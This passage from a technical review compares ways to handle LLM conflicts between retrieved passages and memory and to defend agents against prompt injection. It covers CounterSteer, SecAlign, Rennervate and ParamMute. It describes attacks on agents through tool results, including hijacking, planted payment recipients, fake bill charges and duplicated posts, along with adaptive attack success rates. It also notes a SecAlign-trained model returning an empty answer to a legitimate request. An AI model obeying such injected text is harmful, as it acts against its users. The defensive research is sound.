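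In strict mode, where the passage's answer counts as right even if it is false, Intent-Guided Decoding matched or beat the ordinary prompt on every set of false passages. The largest gain was on NQ-Swap, where Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 63% to 81%. Accuracy on correct passages changed by −3.4 to +1.8 points.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time in Qwen2.5-14B. These are the truth-mode results:

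| Version | False passages | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.7 | 81.4 |
| No answer-level filter | 63.0 | 81.3 |
| No token-level correction | 52.8 | 82.7 |
| One memory prompt instead of three | 54.5 | 85.5 |
| Same starting odds in both modes | 63.1 | 82.7 |
| No reliability scaling | 68.6 | 76.1 |
| Correction always on | 70.5 | 77.5 |

Checking whether the model gives the same answer to several wordings of a question helps almost as much as the token-level correction. Surprisingly, final accuracy fell slightly when GPT-5 chose the snippets, even though 99% of those from correct passages then supported the answer, up from 83%.

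There is still a trade-off between resisting false passages and following correct ones. In truth mode, a larger maximum λ or a smaller d makes the model resist false passages more but follow correct ones less. The researchers call this trade-off a core limitation and suggest learning the strength for each example.

The correct-passage results indicate that the method mostly led the models to follow the passage when their memory was wrong. Without passages, the models answered only 24% to 39% of the questions correctly on two of those three sets, so the passage must often have been right when memory was wrong. Presumably a model that doesn't know an answer gives scattered guesses, and the reliability scaling then reduces the influence of memory. Outdated knowledge is harder to catch this way, because a model that learned a law before it changed may confidently give the old version in all three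 wordings. The researchers did not build their test sets around such changes.

### Reading a conflict from activations

Both methods infer a conflict from output probabilities. If the conflict is also detectable in the activations, an internal intervention could use that signal directly. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, looked for such a signal in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Some prompts contained claims about capitals or Olympic winners. Others contained a request for Python code and a claim that a function or operator the model would normally use had been removed from the language.

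At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream vector h at the first generated token:

P(conflict) = σ(wᵀh + b)

Here σ converts the score into a probability. The probes did very well within one type of task. On factual questions, accuracy rose from about 67% at the first layer to between 97% and 99% at the last. A probe could score about 67% by always answering "conflict", since about two thirds of the examples were conflicts. On code, accuracy was close to 100% from the early layers on, so the probe may have been recognising the wording of the prompts.

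A better test is to train the probe on factual questions and apply it to code. At most layers it then scored about 50%, which is no better than chance because half the code examples were conflicts. The best layer of the 8B model reached 80.7%, compared with about 60% for the best layers of the smaller models. Bae and colleagues conclude that a more general representation of conflict begins to emerge as models grow.

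The evidence for that is weak. The 80.7% is the best result from 32 layers, and only four neighbouring layers were clearly above chance. A nonlinear probe scored highest on the smallest model, at 74.2%, and reached only 65.7% on the 8B model. The linear probe scored 28.4% at one layer of the 3B model, far below chance, so conflicts in code seem to lie on the opposite side of the probe's boundary from conflicts in facts. An operator who relied on that probe would intervene mostly in the wrong cases.

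Probes transfer much better between sets of factual questions. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, probes trained on one set of edited facts scored 97% to 98% on that set and 80% to 89% on three others. Irrelevant text in the prompt made the signal less clear, so the researchers split passages into single statements and discarded the irrelevant ones before probing.

Detecting a conflict is also easier than acting on it. Bae and colleagues used their probes to build steering directions and measured how often steering changed an answer to match the source they wanted. For the 8B model, the overall success rate was 2% on capitals and 12.6% on code when they used a direction found on factual questions.

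### Why spotting a conflict does not settle it

Suppose that a probe detected every conflict perfectly. The operator would still not know which source to follow. Let c be the probability that the context is right and m the probability that memory is right, and assume that the two are independent. If exactly one of them is right, then

P(context is right) = c(1 − m) / [c(1 − m) + m(1 − c)]

The first product is the chance that the context is right and memory wrong, and the second is the chance of the reverse. Suppose a model is right from memory 60% of the time (m = 0.6). If the passage comes from a source that is right 90% of the time (c = 0.9), the probability that the context is the correct one is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. If the source is right 30% of the time (c = 0.3), the probability is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.42), or about 0.22. The conflict could look identical inside the model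 in both cases, but the model should trust the context in the first case and its memory in the second. In general, the context is more likely to be correct exactly when c is greater than m.

Memory and context could also both be wrong. With c = 0.3 and m = 0.6, and if two wrong answers never coincide, memory is right in about 51% of conflicts, the context in 15% and neither in 34%. Abstaining may then be the better choice if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Treating the two sources as independent is also a simplification, since models are trained on the same web that search engines search, and memory and context may therefore share errors.

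Several methods fix the choice of source in advance. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* trains the model to attend more to any statement that its probe flags as a conflict. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) uses a conflict predictor to decide when to amplify the context. Both methods always respond to a detected conflict by giving the context more weight. Intent-Guided Decoding comes closer to deciding for each question, because its formula multiplies starting odds by evidence about confidence. However, its designers choose those starting odds, which do not depend on where the passage came from.

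*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) works out the argument formally and tests it. Its benchmark, GRACE, pairs each question with different sets of facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), some right and some altered. One of the methods tested, AdaCAD, is a version of context-aware decoding that amplifies the context more when the model's predictions with and without it differ more. When the context was false, AdaCAD's average weight in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.375 if the model had learned the right answer and 0.367 if it hadn't, so the size of the difference between predictions gave almost no information about whether the model or the context was right. On false contexts where the model had learned the right answer, AdaCAD answered wrongly 70% of the time, compared with 20% for the same model given the context without AdaCAD.

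CK-PLUG also did badly. Its score on Llama, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 11.4, compared with 27.5 for simply reading the context. Only a quarter of the contexts in this test were intact, so the test was hard for any method that relies on the context.

Pham and Tran's own system lets the operator state how often contexts are right and adjusts the odds of trusting them to match. With a Qwen model, it beat the best competing method by 21 to 26 points when it was given the true share of right contexts and that share was half or less. That advantage depends on knowing the share and on the model having useful knowledge. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 with its preset estimate that 25% of contexts are right, while simply reading the context scored 11.4.

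### What a passage reveals about its source

The value of c depends on where the passage came from, which may not be detectable from the activations. A model computes its activations from its weights and its prompt. If the software pastes in a paragraph without a label, the same paragraph produces the same activations whether it came from an official register or from a forger who copied the register's style, so no probe can distinguish the two sources.

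The text usually does carry some clues about which source to trust, such as plausibility. Sun and colleagues found that a plausible false passage misled GPT-5.2 far more often than an implausible one, so models already discount some bad passages. But they do this less well when several sources compete. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source sometimes cited an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a survey of 2,400 people. All six models nearly always caught that error when they reviewed the claim alone, but in the discussion, impossible statistics still gave a source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did.

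The activations followed the same pattern. In two models, probes could tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the claim stood alone, but fell to near chance when it appeared among other sources. Probes could tell whether a source described a sensible method in both cases. Instructing the models to check the numbers mostly either had little effect or also reduced their trust in valid statistics. An operator might therefore get better results by having the model check each passage separately before combining them, though Pradhan and Goley did not test this as a remedy.

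Source labels are a second clue. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models contradictory facts about invented people and places, attributed to invented sources. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. A model's activations can also carry information about a source's credibility. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a probe on one layer of a model that reads both images and text accounted for 79% of the variation in credibility among news brands. But a label's reliability depends on who attached it. Search software can take the label from the page's address, whereas a forger can write "Civil Registry" at the top of any page. Source ratings are also limited because credibility varies with the claim, as *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes in its discussion of earlier work.

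Agreement between independent sources should be stronger evidence than a label. If memory and a single passage are each right 60% of the time, they are equally likely to be right when they disagree. A copy of the passage doesn't change this, but if a second, independent passage of the same quality agrees with the first, the chance that the passages are right rises to at least 60%. The chance is higher if two mistaken sources would seldom make the same mistake.

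The models that Schuster and colleagues tested did not account for this difference. Showing the same social media post twice made all 13 prefer it to a government source and shifted their preferences by 30 percentage points on average. Listing two different users above a single copy, which is closer to corroboration, shifted them by only 6 points. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original preference. In one small model, fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility removed up to 79% of the effect. Without such a correction, an attacker can give a false page more influence by planting a second copy.

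## Blocking instructions hidden in retrieved text

When a passage contradicts a model's memory, the right response depends on where the passage came from, which the model often can't determine. Commands in retrieved text are simpler to handle because a retrieved page has no authority to give the model orders, whether or not its facts are true. The model should ignore the commands but can still use the facts. This rule applies to almost every retrieved page, and the software that fetched the page can identify which part of the prompt it occupies.

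A fixed internal intervention is therefore better suited to blocking injected instructions than to resolving knowledge conflicts. An intervention against commands can treat all retrieved text alike, provided that following a command and accepting a statement as true depend on different signals in the model.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, Microsoft Azure, 2026) presents the best evidence so far that an operator can find and suppress the signal for obedience. The method protects agents, which are models that call tools such as mail readers or web browsers and act on the results. The attacker controls only the text the tools return. Russinovich counts two outcomes as successful attacks. In tool hijacking, the agent does something the user never requested, such as sending the attacker an email. In argument manipulation, the agent does what the user requested but with a value the attacker chose,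 such as the wrong recipient.

### Five steps to a fixed edit

CounterSteer needs a new steering direction for each model. The procedure for finding one is:

1. Build episodes that match except for one factor, such as how much authority a planted command claims. Run the model on them, and record whether it obeys and what its residual stream contains over the planted text.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activation for resisted commands from the average for obeyed ones. This is the difference-in-means method, applied after removing the average of each group of matching episodes, so that the topic of a document can't influence the direction.
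3. Screen the candidates. A good direction should come out much the same from separate parts of the data, and should distinguish obeyed from resisted commands at a level of claimed authority that the fit never included.
4. Test whether the direction causes obedience. Subtracting it should make the model obey planted commands less often and adding it should make the model obey more often, in both cases without stopping the model from doing its normal work.
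5. Refit the surviving direction on the full set of samples, choose the layers and the strength, and install it.

The installed edit replaces the residual stream vector h with

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

where d is the direction, scaled to length 1, σ is the spread of the fitting activations along d, and α is the strength. The software applies this at three layers, to every token of every tool result, while the model reads the prompt. It does not edit the user's request or the words that the model writes.

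Rescaling restores the vector's original length, so the edit changes only its direction. For example, if h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and ασ = 3, subtracting gives (0, 4) and rescaling gives (0, 5), which removes the part along d. But if the vector for harmless text starts at (0, 5), the same edit moves it to about (−2.6, 4.3). Minder and colleagues instead set the coordinate to a fixed value, so a vector already at that value doesn't change. CounterSteer shifts the vectors for all retrieved text, including text with nothing to remove, which is a drawback.

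CounterSteer has the advantage of not needing a detector. A filter that looks for injections has to make a yes-or-no decision about each text. Any command it misses reaches the model with no protection, and a filter that is too cautious deletes legitimate content. Russinovich measured both problems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted attacks, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. A filter called PIGuard let only 1.1% of attacks succeed, but it deleted 56% of harmless tool messages, and the agent kept 58% of its normal performance. Another filter, PromptGuard-2, deleted no harmless messages but let 20.5% of attacks succeed.

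CounterSteer involves no such decision, so an attacker has none to manipulate. But it steers the model with a fixed strength, which is not enough to block some commands.

### Results on five models

Russinovich fitted the method to five open-weight models from different developers. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with and without CounterSteer. The single-turn tests used held-out examples, and the ranges cover different types of attack. The last column gives performance on AgentDojo tasks with no attack, as a percentage of the unmodified model's.

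| Model | Single-turn attacks, before | After | AgentDojo, before | After | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 4 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98 | 0–14 | 47.5 | 7.9 | 94 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100 | 0–17 | 48.9 | 7.2 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96 | 0–4 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 93 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 81 | 2 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 100 |

These reductions are large for such a simple edit, and the agents still had to read and use the tool results to complete their tasks. Obeying commands and using information therefore seem to be at least partly separable. The Llama row is the weakest evidence because that model completed only about a quarter of the tasks even without attacks, so its performance could not fall much. The edit protected GLM much less in a longer, multi-turn test, where attack success fell only from 94.8% to 78.1%.

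Fixed tests tend to overstate how well a defence works, so Russinovich also used an automated attacker that rewrote its text up to six times in response to the defended agent. CounterSteer reduced this attacker's success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% on Llama. Russinovich did not run adaptive tests on GLM or Gemma. A white-box attacker given the exact direction and strength used on gpt-oss hijacked the agent in 2 of 52 cases. None of 2,052 attacks replayed from a public contest succeeded, but only 128 of them worked on the undefended model, since people had written them to fool other models.

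The 94% figure for gpt-oss is after correcting for unusual spaces and dashes in the model's output, which AgentDojo's checker counts as errors. Without that correction, the figure is 85%.

The edit's effect on how well the model reasons about the edited text matters more for grounding. Russinovich placed standard test questions inside tool results. The edit left gpt-oss's accuracy on school mathematics unchanged at 91.2% but lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 81.0% to 70.2%. The loss appeared only when the right answer was not the first option. An agent that compares claims from several retrieved pages does a similar task, so its answers might get worse too.

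A better direction would probably not remove this performance loss. Two random directions of the same size reduced gpt-oss's normal performance on AgentDojo by 22 and 27 points in an early run, compared with 14.5 for the fitted direction. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how far the activations are pushed. Lowering the strength from 8 to 3 raised the uncorrected performance figure from 82% to 92%, but it also raised attack success from 8.5% to 31.1%.

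### When the attack looks like information

CounterSteer protects much less well against argument manipulation than against tool hijacking. In the fixed tests on web pages, it cut the attack success rate in gpt-oss from 96% to 14%. But when an attacker could try 24 wordings on each of 18 cases, at least one wording worked in 13 of them. (The abstract reads as if CounterSteer resisted 13, but the detailed results show that it resisted only 5.) It did lower the success rate of individual attempts from 71% to 30%. The most successful wordings included mild ones that read like routine corrections, whereas Russinovich had fitted the direction to commands that claimed authority.

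For comparison, Russinovich trained a version of gpt-oss with SecAlign, a fine-tuning method that trains models to ignore planted commands. The same search then worked in only 1 of 18 cases. No other defence in these tests did nearly as well against argument manipulation, though the SecAlign model had the advantage of training on the same families of wording.

The difficulty seems to be timing. Russinovich trained probes to predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's value. The probes scored 0.53 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) over the planted text, and between 0.82 and 0.90 at the point where the model wrote the value into its tool call. In between, the model typically quotes the planted sentence in its reasoning and then adopts it. An edit to the retrieved text may therefore act before the model has decided whether to adopt the value. But steering while the model was writing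 did not help either; 4 of 65 attacks succeeded instead of 5.

Some attacks contain no command at all, only a false statement. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker who can edit the bill need only add a false charge. The agent then does what the user asked, using information that shows no sign of being false. With CounterSteer on gpt-oss, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 46% of banking cases, down from 85% without it. Russinovich reports that the winning attack was a fake line on a bill.

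The fitting data separates obeyed commands from resisted ones, and the edit is supposed to leave the document's information intact, so a passage naming London as the capital of France should be about as convincing as before. Russinovich did not test such passages. The fall from 85% to 46% doesn't show that the model became more sceptical, since the attacker could also use commands.

The rule that retrieved text has no authority also has an exception, because a user may tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Such requests made up 36 of the 180 AgentDojo cases and accounted for all 14 attacks that still succeeded in the main gpt-oss run. In the 141 other usable cases, the defence reduced successful attacks from 55 to none. When a user makes such a request, the agent needs information about which instructions the user meant to authorise, and a constant edit can't provide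 it.

### The cost of refitting for each model

Russinovich describes the contribution as "a recipe, not a vector", because the results differ so much between models. The edit acts at layers 12, 16 and 20 in gpt-oss, at 8, 20 and 32 in Qwen, and at 4, 28 and 36 in Gemma. The edit's strengths can't be compared across models because each depends on the scale of that model's activations. For gpt-oss, the search covered at least 16 directions, 16 strengths and 20 variants of the method, and most candidates failed.

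One direction separated successful attacks from unsuccessful ones on new examples, but steering with it left attack success at about 30%. It evidently reflected the model's decision without causing it. Bae and colleagues' conflict probes similarly detected conflicts well but made poor steering directions.

Another candidate was a signal for whether text looks like a user's message or a tool's output. If injections work because the model mistakes a tool result for a user's request, suppressing this signal should stop them. In gpt-oss, steering along it changed how often the model obeyed injected instructions, and the final edit includes some of this steering. In Qwen, steering at a comparable strength had no effect, so an operator who assumed the gpt-oss result would carry over would have had no protection.

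Refitting can take less than a day. The Llama fit took about 8.6 hours from start to finish on a few GPUs, including roughly 2.3 hours to collect activations and fit the direction. That is probably close to a best case, because Llama was the last of the five fits and Russinovich had standardised the procedure by then. The resulting defence protected Llama only against hijacking, and no strength protected it against argument manipulation on web pages. Russinovich gives no separate times for the gpt-oss and Qwen fits, which developed over the course of the research. For GLM, the AgentDojo evaluation alone took 12.2 hours.

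Evaluation is the main burden, but skipping it would be risky. One of Russinovich's variants for gpt-oss halved the success rate of argument manipulation on development examples, from 12.6% to 6.3%. On held-out examples, though, 16.7% of attacks succeeded against the variant, compared with 4.2% against the existing version, so relying on the development results would have meant installing the weaker defence.

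Even several days of this work is little compared with training a model, so a developer that releases a few models a year could easily do it. The time matters more to a company that runs dozens of fine-tuned variants. Minder and colleagues' direction for context reliance also worked in close relatives of the model they trained it on, but Russinovich fitted a CounterSteer direction to each model separately, so it is unclear whether variants could share one.

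### Finding and deleting the command

An earlier defence, Rennervate, uses the model's internal signals to clean the text instead of editing the activations. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the attention weights from the model's first 32 answer tokens to each token of the retrieved text. The classifier flags the tokens that seem to belong to a planted command, and software deletes them. The model therefore has to start answering from the poisoned text before the software can clean it.

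On five models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, Rennervate reduced attack success rates from between 61% and 86% to at most 0.2%. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more often, reaching 19% on Llama 3. The method was also less effective on tasks absent from its training data. In one unfamiliar combination of tasks, 24% of attacks on Llama 3 succeeded.

Deleting text can also damage the answer. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to compare answers based on cleaned text with answers based on text that had never contained an injection. If cleaning did no harm, each should win half the time. On familiar data, the answers from cleaned text won 44% to 47% of comparisons. When the user's task was to correct grammar, they won only 2% to 17%, mainly because pieces of the injection remained or the classifier had removed words that belonged there. If the software silently cut part of a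 source, readers could also have trouble tracing claims to it.

### Training a model to ignore planted commands

StruQ and SecAlign change the model's weights instead. Both reserve special markers for retrieved text and filter out any copies of those markers that an attacker has added. They then train the model to ignore commands in the marked section.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, illustrate the training data with a user who wants a Python function. The supplied text is "Determine whether a number is prime", followed by a planted question, "Do dinosaurs exist?" Call this prompt x. The wanted answer, y₊, is the function, and the unwanted answer, y₋, is that dinosaurs are extinct. StruQ only makes the wanted answer more likely, by minimising

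−log π(y₊ | x)

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. A language model can write so many different sentences that raising the probability of one good answer does little to lower the probability of a particular bad one. SecAlign therefore uses preference training (DPO), which compares the two:

−log S( β log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here π₀ is the model before this training, S converts a score into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from π₀. The loss falls when the wanted answer gains probability relative to the unwanted one.

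The difference mattered most against attacks optimised automatically using the model's weights. On Mistral-7B, the best of these succeeded 89% of the time without a defence, 27% with StruQ and 1% with SecAlign. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 97%, 45% and 8%. StruQ also lowered Llama's general helpfulness score by about 4.5 points, but SecAlign did not.

That last result did not extend to agents. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that the original SecAlign reduced the share of web-navigation tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed from 62.2% to 45.9%. One cause was that the training data always placed the planted command at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, that is often the user's own request. A model trained this way returned an empty answer when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust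 a rent payment.

Placing about half of the planted commands at the start of the text solved most of this problem, raising the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5% in a direct comparison. The researchers also replaced training answers from a much weaker model with answers from the model they were training. With both changes, Llama lost at most 2.7 points on any of eight performance tests, and attack success on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Zhang and colleagues, who built PFaithBench, had found a similar shortcut when they trained models to abstain. Both results suggest that the variety of the training examples matters as much as the training method.

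Models trained to resist injected instructions can still be broken. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) reports white-box attacks with success rates of up to 70% against StruQ and SecAlign. SecAlign had earlier withstood most attacks of the kind Russinovich used in the white-box test, so CounterSteer's 2 failures in 52 may also understate what a stronger attacker could do.

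### Protection, performance and access

Russinovich's tests on gpt-oss allow a fairly direct comparison. The first column of figures shows how often the attacker that rewrites its text succeeds, the second shows how much normal performance the model keeps, and the third counts the cases in which the search for argument manipulation succeeded. CounterSteer's performance is slightly lower here than in the earlier table because the figure comes from a separate run. AGRI uses a probe to detect an injection and then inserts a warning into the model's reasoning.

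| Defence | Adaptive attacks, % | Performance kept, % | Argument search | What the operator must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 100 | 18 of 18 | – |
| CounterSteer | 17.5 | 90.6 | 13 of 18 | edit activations |
| SecAlign | 16.0 | 90.4 | 1 of 18 | train the weights |
| AGRI | 14.3 | 78.0 | not tested | read activations |
| PIGuard | 16.6 | 58.2 | not tested | filter the text |
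| PromptGuard-2 | 52.7 | 100 | not tested | filter the text |

CounterSteer and SecAlign are nearly equal on the first two measures, and SecAlign is much better on the third. Russinovich did not test the improved Meta-SecAlign recipe, which might do even better on performance. On this evidence, an operator who can fine-tune the model has good reason to do so, especially if the agent makes payments or sends messages.

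CounterSteer's advantage in the access it requires is also smaller than it seems, because anyone who can edit a model's activations usually has its weights. SecAlign's training used four GPUs and adjusted less than 0.5% of the weights. CounterSteer still better suits operators who must keep the original weights, perhaps because they have already tested or certified them. They can switch it off at any time, and it leaves the output unchanged when a prompt has no tool results. It also adds no measurable delay.

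Customers can't apply either method to a closed model unless the provider installs it. Rennervate may be more useful to them. Zhong and colleagues suggest running it on a small open-weight model that cleans retrieved text before it reaches the closed model. This setup would need only one consumer graphics card.

For argument manipulation, Russinovich recommends adding a control outside the model. One such control, ROPE, accepts a value for a sensitive argument, such as a payment recipient, only if the value comes from the user or from a source the user named. ROPE should therefore block a recipient planted in an unrelated email, but it would presumably still accept a false charge on a bill the user asked the agent to pay.

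## Suppressing memory layers and then training

An operator can both edit a model's activations, as CounterSteer does, and retrain its weights, as SecAlign does. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the output of the feed-forward layers that seem to supply memorized answers, then trains the weakened model to answer from its passages. The resulting model follows documents much more often than the original, though training alone achieves most of that improvement.

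### Layers that are more active when the model ignores the passage

In an example from Huang and colleagues' conference slides, a passage states that the NeurIPS 2025 conference will be in San Diego, but the model answers "Vancouver" from memory. They call an answer unfaithful if it contradicts the passage or is unrelated to it.

For their pilot study they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and treated each feed-forward layer as a store of paired keys and values:

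FFN(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Here aᵢ measures how strongly the input x matches the i-th key, and vᵢ is what the layer then adds to the residual stream. Each pair is one neuron. The activation ratio R is the share of a layer's neurons that are active, a rough measure of how much stored knowledge the layer contributes. For each layer, the quantity of interest is

ΔR = R(unfaithful answers) − R(faithful answers)

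The layers that stood out as more active when the answer was unfaithful lie about 70% to 90% of the way through the model, or roughly layers 23 to 29 of the 32 in Llama.

That is only a correlation, and an unfamiliar subject might raise both the activation ratio and the error rate. The researchers therefore suppressed these layers to test whether they influence the answer. This improved faithfulness more than suppressing the bottom layers, the middle layers or a random set. Suppressing feed-forward layers also worked better than suppressing attention.

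This is reasonable evidence that the location matters in Llama, but it may not hold for every kind of passage. Li, Chen and Tong removed modules from Gemma-2b one at a time and found that, when the document was a false paragraph, almost every removal made the memorized answer more likely. ParamMute depends on suppression making that answer less likely. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the models differ and ParamMute suppresses several layers together and then retrains, but a feed-forward layer's role may depend on the passage, as an attention head's does.

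### The suppression and the two losses

ParamMute multiplies the activations in the selected layers by a coefficient λ. Because the layer's output is a sum over those activations, this scales the whole output:

x″ = x′ + λ · FFN(x′)

A layer is unchanged at λ = 1 and adds nothing at λ = 0. Lowering λ made the model more faithful. But when Huang and colleagues suppressed more than ten layers, the model used the passage much less, presumably because the extra layers do more than store facts.

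The second stage trains a small set of added weights, an adapter, on questions q with a passage c and a correct answer y*. One loss is the ordinary one, which makes the correct answer more likely when the passage is present:

L₁ = −log P(y* | q, c)

The other requires the passage to make a difference of at least γ:

L₂ = max(0, γ − log P(y* | q, c) + log P(y* | q))

With γ = 1 and natural logarithms, chosen for illustration, L₂ is zero if the passage raises the probability of "San Diego" from 0.2 to 0.9, because the difference in logs is about 1.5. If the passage raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the difference is 0.12 and the loss is 0.88, although the model is right with and without the passage. Since no probability can exceed 1, L₂ reaches zero only if the model gives the correct answer a probability below about 0.37 without the passage, so this loss rewards the model for forgetting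 facts it knows well.

After training, the software merges the adapter into the model's weights, so setting λ back to 1 would not restore the original model, whereas switching off CounterSteer would.

### A benchmark of conflicts the model really has

Most earlier tests of context reliance used conflicts that researchers had invented, and their results varied widely. In one study that Jeripity Venkata cites, models relied on memory less than 3.6% of the time when they had 50 to 100 passages. An altered passage can also be implausible, so rejecting it may be correct.

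Huang and colleagues' benchmark, CoFaithfulQA, avoids this by leaving the passages unaltered. It starts from existing sets of questions with supporting text, including HotpotQA, NewsQA and Natural Questions. The researchers first find out what the model answers from memory, then keep the questions where that answer conflicts with the correct passage. The conflicts are therefore mistakes the model actually makes, which are closer to the errors an operator hopes retrieval will fix.

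Given the passage and no other help, Llama produced the passage's answer 63.4% of the time on CoFaithfulQA, but only 15.2% of the time on ConFiQA, an older benchmark with counterfactual passages. A developer who looked only at ConFiQA would greatly overestimate how often the model ignores correct documents.

In every CoFaithfulQA item, however, the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong, so a model that copied every passage without judgment would score very well.

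### How much comes from suppression and how much from training

The headline gains are 6.17 percentage points on CoFaithfulQA and 54.63 on ConFiQA, both measured against the untouched model given the same passage. The method's scores are much closer to those of other trained models. In the table, "passage" is the percentage of answers that matched the passage, and "memory" is the percentage that matched what the model had answered without the passage.

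| Method | Passage, CoFaithfulQA | Passage, ConFiQA | Memory, CoFaithfulQA | Memory, ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 63.4 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 21.0 |
| Prompting | 62.2 | 31.6 | 10.0 | 14.5 |
| COIECD | 62.8 | 60.7 | 10.3 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.7 | 67.1 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| Context-DPO | 65.6 | 66.3 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| DDR | 69.5 | 67.5 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 71.0 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
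| ParamMute | 69.6 | 69.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 |

Context-DPO, DDR and KAFT are training methods that leave the feed-forward layers at full strength. KAFT beat ParamMute on ConFiQA, and DDR was 0.1 points behind ParamMute on CoFaithfulQA. ParamMute's clearest advantage was giving the fewest memorized answers on both benchmarks, though by less than a point on each.

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved about 70% of ParamMute's gain on CoFaithfulQA and 95% of it on ConFiQA. The rest of ParamMute, including the suppression and the second loss, added the remaining 1.9 and 2.7 points. Huang and colleagues removed one stage at a time and found that both contribute, but suppression probably adds no more than 2 or 3 points to a trained model.

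Suppression without training looks even worse. The researchers measured how similar each model's answers were to the passage's answer and to the original memorized answer, with a score of 1 meaning identical.

| Model | Similarity to the passage's answer | Similarity to the memorized answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched, no passage | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Untouched, with passage | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Suppressed, not trained | 0.63 | 0.49 |
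| ParamMute | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The first row shows that the memorized answer and the passage's answer are fairly similar, at 0.58. A perfectly faithful model would therefore score 1 in the first column and about 0.58 in the second, and ParamMute came close to this. The suppressed model scored below 0.58 for similarity to the memorized answer, but its answers weren't much like the passage's answer either. Suppression seems to have weakened the model's memory without making it rely on the passage instead.

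The slides do not specify whether the suppressed model was given the passage. If it was, suppression alone made the model worse at using documents, since similarity to the passage's answer fell from 0.81 to 0.63. If it was not, the row shows only that suppression disrupts recall. Either way, the answers that matched the documents came from the trained model.

The first table also gives reason to doubt that memory caused most of the errors. On ConFiQA, at least 64% of the unmodified model's answers matched neither the passage nor memory, since the percentages for those two add up to only 36. With ParamMute, answers matching memory fell by 12.4 points and answers matching the passage rose by 54.6, so most of the gain seems to have come from answers that had matched neither. On CoFaithfulQA, about 30% of ParamMute's answers still didn't match the passage, but only 6.2% matched memory, so muting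 memory further could fix few of the remaining errors.

The untouched model's score on ConFiQA is also uncertain. The paper gives it as 15.20% in one place and 22.52% in another, and the higher figure would reduce the gain to about 47 points.

### When the passage is wrong

Both losses treat the answer in the passage as correct, so nothing in the training teaches the model to doubt a document. A showcase example in the code repository, OpenBMB's *ParamMute* (2025), shows the consequence. The passage is a fake news article claiming that Joe Biden became the 45th president in January 2017, and the question is who the 45th president is. The original Llama answers that it was Donald Trump and that Biden was the 46th, while ParamMute answers "Joe Biden".

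A summary of the article should name Biden too. But the prompt contained only the article and the question, much as a search tool would present them, and in that setting the original model's correction is more useful.

The ConFiQA result is the same behaviour on a larger scale. ConFiQA's passages contain false statements, so a gain of 54.6 points means that the model repeated those statements far more often. Suppose ParamMute adds 6.2 points of correct answers when a conflicting passage is true, as on CoFaithfulQA, and loses 12.4 points when it is false, which is how far memorized answers fell on ConFiQA. It would then reduce the number of correct answers if more than a third of the conflicting passages were false. This rough calculation assumes that the memorized answers on ConFiQA were true and counts a repeated falsehood as no worse than any other error.

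Huang and colleagues tested ParamMute with noisy retrieval and on FaithEval's counterfactual questions, but neither test gives a model credit for rejecting a claim in a document. Noise is a different problem from a convincing false passage, and FaithEval counts the passage's false conclusion as the right answer.

### Lost abilities and other models

When tested without passages, the altered model solved only 9.93% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 64.06% for the original model. These problems require calculation more than recall, so the loss goes well beyond the memorized facts that ParamMute is meant to suppress. Training the model to take answers from a passage may also have contributed. An operator could use the altered model only for questions with documents, but many of those also require some arithmetic or reasoning.

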